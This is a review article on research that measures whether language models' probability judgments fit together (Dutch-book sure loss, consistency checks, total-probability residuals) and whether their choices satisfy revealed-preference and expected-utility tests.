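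Cho and Koshiyama ran two further checks of coherence on five tuned models. The first tested the conjunction rule, which people break in the Linda problem: two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. The models broke it in 0% to 10% of cases in English. The second, which the paper calls dose-response, gave a model progressively stronger evidence in one direction over four steps, which should move its probability steadily in that direction. The probability moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases, and in up to 47% in some other languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke the conjunction rule in English but failed a third of the dose-response comparisons.

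Cho and Koshiyama conclude that tuning corrects errors on one-step rules more easily than it produces consistent reasoning over several steps. But the conjunction rule is famous and easy to state, so models may well have learned it from text about the Linda problem before any tuning. They did not run either check on a base model, so their results cannot show that tuning caused the low rate of conjunction errors.

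## Tests of whether stated probabilities fit together

Cho and Koshiyama could compute Skew without knowing whether any of their invented students passed, because the rules of probability determine what the two answers must add up to. Any set of logically related questions can be checked in a similar way. If a model gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance and heavy rain a 40% chance, the two numbers can't both be right, whether or not it rains. These tests don't require knowing the correct answers, so researchers can run them on events years away or on questions that nobody will ever settle.

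### Betting against a forecaster

Each stated probability can be treated as a price at which the model will buy or sell a bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance, for example, would buy or sell for $0.70 a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. By de Finetti's theorem, a finite list of such prices either fits a single probability distribution or allows a Dutch book, a set of trades that earns the person trading with the model a profit in every possible outcome.

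The proof has two parts. If a distribution agrees with every price, any combination of tickets has an expected profit of zero under it. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so none exists. If no distribution agrees with every price, the price list lies outside the set of coherent price lists. That set is convex, so a flat plane can separate it from the price list, and the slopes of that plane are the stakes of a set of bets that makes money in every outcome.

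Cho and Koshiyama give the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The bettor buys half a ticket on each, which costs 0.35 + 0.075 = 0.425. Exactly one of the two events happens, so the tickets pay 0.50 and the model loses 0.075 either way. If the probabilities had added up to more than 100%, the bettor would have sold both tickets instead. For an event and its opposite, the sure loss per unit of total stake is always half the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%.

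Longer lists need a general method. Divide the possible outcomes finely enough that each one settles every event. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the stake on event i, negative for a sale. The largest sure loss is

L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The minimum is the bettor's worst outcome for a given set of stakes, and the maximum is taken over stakes to make that outcome as good as possible. Total stakes are limited because the bettor could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet. L can be computed exactly as a linear program, and Andrews proposed it as a measure for language models. It is zero if the probabilities are coherent and positive if they are not.

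Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that L is also the distance from the list to the nearest coherent one, measured by the largest change to any single probability. For the startup, the nearest coherent answers are 77.5% and 22.5%, each 7.5 points from the model's answers. The "loss" is only a unit of measurement, since nobody is actually trading against these models.

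### The first tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed their method from research on people. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather in 2025 and half about politics and society by that year. For each pair A and B, a model judged each event alone and in combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". The researchers then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example:

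- Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The sums calculated from people's answers deviate from zero in a regular way. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like Z₁, average about zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like Z₃, are positive, and those with two extra are about twice as large. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 all showed this pattern, with smaller deviations in the larger models.

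A pull towards 50% would explain this pattern. Suppose every answer is 0.8 times some coherent probability, plus 0.1. The coherent parts cancel in both sums, leaving 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for Z₁ and 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 for Z₃. Zhu and Griffiths derive such a pull from the Bayesian Sampler, a theory in which people imagine a few cases and blend the result with a prior expectation centred on 50%. They conjecture that training on next-word prediction leads models to do something similar. The pattern is weak evidence for their conjecture, since a program that answered 50% to everything would show it too. They did not compare any base model with its tuned version, so tuning could equally be the source of the pull.

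In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to real forecasting questions. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. From these they built 500 sets of linked questions for each of ten checks. Models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini, answered each question separately.

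Paleka and colleagues also measure inconsistency by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but their bettor trades against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. This makes errors near 0% and 100% count for more. For an event and its opposite, probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, while 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so both pairs are off by ten points. Both score 0.05 under the linear program, but the logarithmic measure gives about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as a failure if it scored at least 0.01, roughly the score of the 50% and 60% pair.

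They also computed each forecaster's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the table, a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. Each cell gives the figure for the website questions first, then the figure for the news questions.

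| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | same probability in both wordings | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

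Consistency on the conditional check correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions. On negation, the simplest check, more consistent forecasters were more accurate on one set but less accurate on the other. These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, after the researchers dropped any that scored worse than 0.25, and more capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably make them more accurate, so consistency didn't seem to cause accuracy in these data.

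### Fourteen questions about one stock

Testing only a few chosen rules misses any incoherence those rules don't cover. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this by fixing a set of events and running the full linear program on it. They gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which would fall into one of four ranges. The four ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain event, and the models gave a probability for each in a separate session. The researchers repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

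In one case a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise", although the two parts add up to only 78.33%. If a ticket on each outcome pays 1 and is priced at the model's probability, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

Across 15 models, the average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

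GPT-OSS-120B's low sure loss depended on how the questions were asked. In further tests on this model, Andrews and Sarkar inserted a short note from the user before the question. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" significantly raised the sure loss. Notes expressing optimism about the stock, or a gut feeling of 70% that the user admitted was uninformed, raised it the most, by up to about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt left almost no sure loss beyond rounding error, so the model could evidently make its probabilities fit together when it saw all the questions at once. Random variation didn't cause the inconsistency, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

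The subject also matters. On Cho and Koshiyama's everyday scenarios, the same model had an average Skew of +6.3 points, which implies an average sure loss of at least 0.03, about 15 times its figure for stocks. Unlike a story about a student facing an exam, a table of past returns gives the model a frequency to start from.

### Adding up over unknown causes

The most detailed test of recent models is *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026). LawZero, a research non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a safe AI system that would answer questions with probabilities instead of acting on its own. The system's training would penalise inconsistent probabilities for the hidden explanations of the data. Potash tested whether ordinary frontier models already give consistent probabilities for such explanations without this training.

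The test uses the *law of total probability*. If exactly one of several states z must hold, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z).

In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt gives each source's past record, but not whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

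The model answers five questions about this item: how likely the plant is to close, how likely the newspaper is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each of those two cases. With K possible states there are 1 + 2K questions. Each goes out as a separate call, so the model can't adjust one answer to match another. Potash then combines the model's own answers about the parts into a figure D and compares it with the model's direct answer:

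residual = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of D.

The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%. Near the middle of the range, a gap of 2.5 percentage points gives a residual of roughly 0.1. A model that got every part of the textile item right but answered 40% to the direct question would have a residual of about 0.41.

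A large residual could just mean that the model's answers wobble. Potash therefore put a subset of the items in three wordings ("What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…"). If an item's residuals are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the model is inconsistent about that item. If they are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, it is merely unstable, and averaging over wordings would fix the problem. To separate the two across many items, Potash treats each residual as a fixed value for the item plus noise from the wording. Let σ² be the average variance between wordings. Averaging three wordings still leaves σ²/3 of noise, so the persistent part is

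√(average of the squared item means − σ²/3),

or zero if the quantity under the root is negative.

The seven models had the following results. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval for the persistent part excludes zero.

| Model | Average size of residual | Noise from rewording | Persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
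| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* |

The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, a difference that is not statistically significant. The first column is the average absolute residual over 90 items. The persistent part is a root-mean-square over the reworded items, which gives extra weight to large errors. DeepSeek's persistent part is high because the model is consistently off on a few items, although it is almost exactly right on most.

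Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging answers across several wordings would help. Gemini's residuals scatter just as much, but around values other than zero. No simple correction would remove these persistent errors, because their direction varies from item to item.

Some items stated every probability and needed only a calculation. On those about a source's reliability or a machine fault, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055, though there were only five items of each kind. Vague wording alone did little harm. When the machine-fault items described frequencies with words like "usually", six of the seven models averaged between 0.04 and 0.11. Items that combined several linked claims were much harder. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.38 on these even when the prompt stated all the numbers,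 and 0.80 when it didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.01 and 0.16 in the same two conditions.

In another set of items, the models had to predict what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, such as charging every battery slowly, when technicians had in fact chosen the charging speed case by case. The models were nearly perfect, with one error each by DeepSeek and GLM. DeepSeek gave a 67.35% chance that a slowly charged battery would keep its capacity. That was the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better production line. DeepSeek's own answers about each line implied a chance of 60.5%.

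Longer reasoning was not associated with more consistent answers. The two most consistent models wrote about 400 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. Differences between companies could explain this, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same item within each model. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. However, the models did not all run at the same effort setting, and the within-model comparison used only 83 sets of reworded questions per model.

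### Does incoherence give away a wrong answer?

Potash's items have exact correct answers, so the residual can be compared with the error of the model's direct answer. Within each model, larger residuals tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less.

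Part of this is bound to happen. The correct answer is the same for both routes, so if the direct answer and D are far apart, they can't both be close to it:

size of residual ≤ error of direct answer + error of D.

The residual is the signed error of the direct answer minus the signed error of D, so a residual of 0.5 guarantees that at least one of the two is wrong by 0.25 or more. The correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the direct error is also partly mechanical, because the direct error is part of the residual. If the two errors were independent draws from the same bell curve, the rank correlation would still be roughly 0.35. Real errors may not behave like that, but Haiku's 0.40 is only slightly above this rough baseline, while GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.62 is well above it.

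A large residual is a useful warning because anyone can compute it without knowing the truth, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the residual was large, the figure built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Answers with residuals of 0.1 or less were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near a probability of 50%.

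### A model trained to give probabilities

Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, so one might expect Jev to do well on coherence too. Li, He and Li (2026, *Beyond Calibration*) tested Jev in September against Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with Qwen's extended reasoning switched off.

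The researchers used 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a premise, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, the systems judged whether "the label is X" and, separately, whether "the label is not X". The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average. Qwen's differed by 12.2 points when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 29.3 points when the researchers took them from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

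Qwen's two sets of answers also erred in opposite directions. When its answers were read from its next-word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. On average, it gave 11% to "the label is entailment" and only 42% to "the label is not entailment". When it wrote out its probabilities, it accepted both statements in 47 pairs. A coherence score therefore depends on both the model and how its answers are read, which also complicates comparisons between base and tuned models.

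Jev was not coherent either. The probabilities it gave to the three labels in separate questions added up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% on 159 of the 160 items. Repeating identical requests showed that random variation would account for a miss of only 1.3 points. When the three labels were options in a single question, their probabilities always added up to exactly 100%. The results fit the idea that training for calibration helps coherence, but they can't establish it, because TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design and there is no untrained version to compare it with.

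### Probabilities read from inside the model

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained a *probe* instead of asking models for probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and theirs estimated whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They applied it to 12 open models from 2024 and 2025, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

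The researchers tested how well a model's belief holds up alongside its other beliefs. A model may strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" while also treating "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. For each statement P that the model believed, the researchers took every other statement x that it did not reject and probed the sentence "Given x, P". The *stability* of P is the share of these sentences in which support for P stayed above the model's threshold for belief. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. Instruction-tuned models usually had higher stability than their matching base models, but the size of the difference varied, and sometimes the base model had higher stability.

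At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements passed an exact test of coherence, but the median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, depending on the subject. Unlike the other tests here, this one uses a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. The sentence therefore cannot be more likely to be true than P alone, a restriction that ordinary conditional probability does not impose. Some of the incoherence may also come from the probe, which is itself a trained classifier.

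To test whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but this effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 combinations and clearly reversed in one. A stable belief is not necessarily a good one, because a false belief that no evidence can shift would score as very stable.

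### Passing without knowing anything

A useless forecaster that passes these tests is easy to design. A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation and paraphrase checks of Paleka and colleagues. Li and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy every rule in their test by answering one third to every "the label is X" and two thirds to every "the label is not X", though its answers would carry no information about any item. Adding more kinds of question catches some of these forecasters, but not all. For example, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent on any set of events.

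Passing a test also shows only that a model's probabilities fit together on the questions tested. Adding events to a set can raise the largest sure loss but never lower it. Andrews and Sarkar started with separate questions about two stocks, and GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss rose significantly when they added questions linking the two.

Extreme confidence can also hide incoherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a Qwen reasoning model on two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The model's confidence in the second step, once it is given the answer to the first, should be at least as high as its confidence in the whole question. When the model stated its confidence in words, it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but its confidence was nearly always close to 100%, which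 left little room for inconsistency. When confidence was measured by how often 16 attempts gave the same answer, the model broke the rule on 31% of questions.

Some of that 31% may be reasonable behaviour. The second question reveals the correct answer to the first step, so a model that had confidently picked the wrong director may reasonably become less sure of the birthplace. With only 16 attempts per question, chance will also produce some violations.

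Matta and colleagues report that written reasoning and training on human feedback made models' confidence a better guide to which answers were right, but did not restore coherence.

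## Tests of choices, with and without extended reasoning

A model can give consistent probabilities and still make inconsistent choices. Choices are harder to fault than probabilities, because a preference for apples over pears can't be a mistake. But economists can check whether all of someone's choices could come from one fixed set of tastes, whatever those tastes are. Several teams have run such checks on language models, and some have also tested whether choices become more consistent when a model writes out its reasoning first.

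### What purchases reveal

Suppose an agent buys one basket of fruit when it could have afforded another. Its choice reveals that it likes the first basket at least as much as the second. If the second basket was cheaper, the agent must like the first one more, since otherwise it would have done better to buy the second and spend the change on extra fruit. Economists call this inference *revealed preference*.

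Now suppose the agent makes two shopping trips with a budget of 10 each time.

| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |

On trip 1 the agent bought 2 apples and 4 pears when it could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears and had 2 left in its budget, so it prefers the bundle it bought. Its purchase on trip 2 revealed the opposite preference, so fixed tastes can't explain both purchases.

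The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such conflicts. If an agent's purchases show, directly or through a chain, that it likes basket A at least as much as basket B, it must not buy B when A is cheaper. An agent that always spent half its money on each fruit would satisfy the axiom. It would buy 5 apples and 2.5 pears on trip 1 and the reverse on trip 2, and each basket would have cost 12.5 on the other trip, which is over budget.

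The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function makes every purchase the best one the agent could afford. The function can always be one in which more is never worse and extra units matter less and less. Usually many functions fit the same purchases. Andrews values the theorem because it makes the test complete, meaning that if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of them can show that the model was not maximising some utility function.

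GARP either holds or fails, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that detailed data on one person almost always contain at least a few violations. Researchers therefore report how close the data come to satisfying GARP, usually with Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index* (CCEI). To compute it, they shrink every budget by the same factor when working out which other baskets the agent could have afforded, and find the largest factor at which the violations disappear. In the fruit example, the violation remains when the budgets shrink to 9, because the other basket cost 8. At a budget of 8, the other basket is no longer strictly cheaper, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. The index is 0.8, which roughly means that the agent wasted up to 20% of its money.

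An agent like this is vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades that drains its funds. Suppose the two price lists belong to two towns and the agent shops in both. A trader could buy 4 apples and 2 pears in the first town for 8 and sell them to the agent in the second for 10. The trader could then buy 2 apples and 4 pears in the second town for 8 and sell them to the agent in the first for 10. The trader would make a profit of 4 on sales of 20, and could repeat the trades until the agent ran out of money.

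Some economists use an index based on this profit instead of the CCEI. As Andrews explains, the CCEI can equal 1 despite a violation if a basket the agent passed over cost exactly the whole budget. The money-pump indices avoid this problem, but they can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly.

GARP is a weak requirement when the "goods" are payoffs. Suppose the two numbers in a basket are the dollars paid if a fair coin lands heads and if it lands tails. Then (2, 4) and (4, 2) are the same gamble, and an agent that pays 10 for one when the other costs 8 has made a mistake on trip 1. That choice doesn't violate GARP until it is combined with trip 2, because the agent could care more about tails. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes stricter versions of the efficiency index that detect such mistakes and can also test for expected utility.

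### Language models on a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 budgets of this kind. In each session the model made 25 choices, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. The four pairs of goods were payoffs in two uncertain outcomes; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran 100 sessions for each pair and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The table shows the average CCEI, and its last two columns give GPT-3.5's scores under changed conditions.

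| Goods | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky payoffs | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, and 81 to 95 of its 100 sessions contained no violations of GARP. The test could have detected an erratic model, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP.

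However, the high scores depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers changed the way prices were written from "1 point = X units" to the equivalent "Y points = 1 unit", every score fell, and in the task about a stranger the model tended to buy more of whichever payoff had become more expensive. Scores also fell when the model had to pick from eleven listed options instead of naming its own split. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller.

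Chen and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always splits its points evenly, like the shopper who spends half on each fruit, satisfies GARP perfectly. An agent that always buys equal quantities does too. To score as low as 0.698, the model must have switched between rules or got the prices wrong on some questions.

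Tests with two goods also can't detect one kind of inconsistency. With three or more goods, an agent can pass every direct comparison and still prefer bundle A to B, B to C and C to A. This can't happen with two goods, because any purchases that conflict through a chain include a pair that conflicts directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that supermarkets and financial markets would be a harder test.

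Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the tasks on risk and on sharing with a stranger, using four models newer than GPT-3.5. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average scores between 0.994 and 1.000, and unlike GPT-3.5's, their scores did not change significantly when they chose from a list of fixed options. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, still scored lower with fixed options. Llama's score on the risk task, for example, fell from 0.953 to 0.853.

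The small models did worse again when all 25 questions came in one prompt. Qwen's index for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739. The opposite happened with probabilities about a stock, where seeing all the questions at once removed almost all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. In the standard version of the budget task, each question came with the earlier questions and the model's answers to them, so a small model could find a rule and stick to it. A single prompt requires the model to plan 25 answers at once, which may be too hard for a model of that size.

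### Do assigned roles make choices less consistent?

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist. Its average CCEI was 0.127 as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist, compared with 0.916 without a specialist role. Wen concludes that specialisation conflicts with economic rationality, and Andrews cites the result as evidence that assigned roles lower compliance with GARP.

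The evidence for this is poor. An index of 0.127 would mean conflicts in which the agent spent 10 and passed over baskets that cost less than 1.30. Misread prices or badly formatted answers could explain errors that large as easily as a biotechnologist's priorities could. The agent without a specialist role also had 99 violations in 100 sessions, so something was wrong even without the specialist roles. Wen lists GPT-3.5's index as 0.873, although Chen and colleagues report at least 0.997 under the standard wording.

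Wang and colleagues found no such effect when they assigned 14 personas, including several occupations, to each of their four models. None of the personas significantly changed the CCEI. Chen and colleagues had likewise found no effect of age, sex, education or ethnic group on GPT-3.5. Personas did change the models' preferences in games about sharing, bargaining and risk, where Wang and colleagues found a significant shift in 36% of their comparisons. On the better evidence, a persona changes a model's preferences without making its choices less consistent.

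### The four axioms of expected utility

GARP allows any well-behaved tastes. Expected utility theory asks for more. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote tests for each of them:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. The researchers asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and counted a changed answer as a violation.
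- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some questions were about money and others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and the model was supposed to switch to the gamble once and stay there.
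- *Independence*: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options does not change which is better. The certainty effect violates this axiom.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, across the model families tested. Tak and colleagues consider models without reasoning too inconsistent for economic experiments, because they often fail even these basic tests. The reasoning models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

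Two features of the tests limit what this result shows. Andrews notes that no finite list of answers can violate axioms such as continuity, because they have no content for a finite set of options. The continuity test instead checks whether a model prefers better odds, a different property, though a useful one to know about. In addition, the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. One question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. To follow the instruction, the model only had to work out that the first option is worth $23.40 on average and the second $16.70, so passing such a test reveals little about whether it has stable preferences of its own.

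A model's answer also doesn't always follow from its written reasoning. Offered $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B went back and forth over whether a machine that can't receive money should have a preference. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Choosing by expected value

Tak and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a certain sum and a gamble, without telling them what to aim for. Under the rules used to generate the questions, a typical one would offer $50 for certain or a 45% chance of $122, which is worth about $55 on average. The gamble's average value was always 5% to 15% above or below the certain sum. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B chose whichever option was worth more on average, switching almost exactly where the two were equal. Without reasoning, models often gambled at about the same rate whatever the odds.

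The reasoning versions of Qwen3 also showed hardly any loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They accepted a coin flip roughly when the possible gain exceeded the possible loss. This is coherent, but a consistently cautious agent would satisfy the axioms just as well.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which one of its authors summarises on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, found aversion to risk rather than neutrality. It estimated risk attitudes from the internal scores that twelve models gave to the options in an investment task, and all twelve were risk-averse to varying degrees. The models rejected options that were worse in every respect, but their preferences changed with the prompt. They also violated the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding a third option should not change the relative odds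 of choosing the first two. The decoy effect also violates this principle. Reading a model's internal scores is very different from letting it reason before it answers, so the two studies may both be right about what they measured.

In one task in *Sparks of Rationality*, models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A red ball won the same prize from either urn. Even with reasoning on, most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, showing much stronger *ambiguity aversion* than people usually do.

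This choice alone does not break the rules of expected utility. Someone who thinks the unknown urn holds only 20 red balls is right to avoid it when betting on red. The contradiction, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous, appears when the same person also prefers the known urn for a bet on black, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance. In the prompts that Tak and colleagues describe, only red wins, so the models may have been inconsistent or may have consistently expected the unknown urn to hold fewer red balls than black.

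A second oddity is harder to defend. People usually ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for it, which psychologists call the *endowment effect*. Every model Tak and colleagues tested did the reverse. Averaged over a set of small items, Qwen3-4B would sell an item for $5.17 but pay $7.89 for one. Taken literally, those prices make the model a money pump, because a trader could buy an item from it, sell it straight back, and gain $2.72 each time.

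The researchers wondered whether the word "sell" implied to the model that the item was unwanted. They tried a version in which the item was a gift and somebody else asked to buy it, but the average selling price was only $4.13. They also suggest that models trained to be helpful set fair prices instead of pursuing their own interests. A model that favours whoever it trades with would ask too little and offer too much. Nobody has tested this by comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same items.

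Qwen3-4B also required less extra money to wait longer, when it should have required more. The larger Qwen3-8B correctly required more, so this error may disappear in bigger models. The reversed endowment effect, however, appeared at every size tested.

Emotional prompts had much the same effect as the personas. When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. The prompt still affected the model's choices when it used reasoning. Often the model worked out what a frightened person would do and then did it.

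### More reasoning, but no less bias

If reasoning makes choices more rational, longer reasoning should also weaken cognitive biases. Obada Kraishan tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using newer and mostly much larger models. The study used 30 short management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of four model families and, where possible, limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Kraishan asked each question ten times, making 12,350 calls to seven models in total.

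The reasoning versions were no less biased than their counterparts. On a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the direction of the shift, they scored 0.031 higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Within each model, the size of the bias did not reliably fall as reasoning grew longer.

The direction of the biases was more surprising. In the table, a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

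| Bias | Usual pattern in people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | estimates move towards an irrelevant number | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | easily remembered events seem more common | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | past investment encourages more investment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | evidence for one's existing view counts for more | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
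| Framing | choices depend on whether the wording stresses gains or losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

All seven models showed anchoring, the only bias that ran in the human direction. Framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion ran the opposite way in every model. With just five scenarios per bias, however, only anchoring and reversed framing remained statistically significant after Kraishan corrected for the number of tests.

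One reason for caution about the reversals is that Malberg and colleagues found mostly human-like biases when they ran the same benchmark on older models. Kraishan suggests that heavier tuning may have pushed newer models past neutrality into the opposite biases, but can't separate this effect from those of the small selection of scenarios and the different sampling. A reversal shared by seven models from four companies could also come from an error in the codes that define which direction counts as human-like. Kraishan has published the data and the code, so others can check.

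Anchoring fell in all five scenarios when the prompt included an instruction to restate every number before answering. The average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

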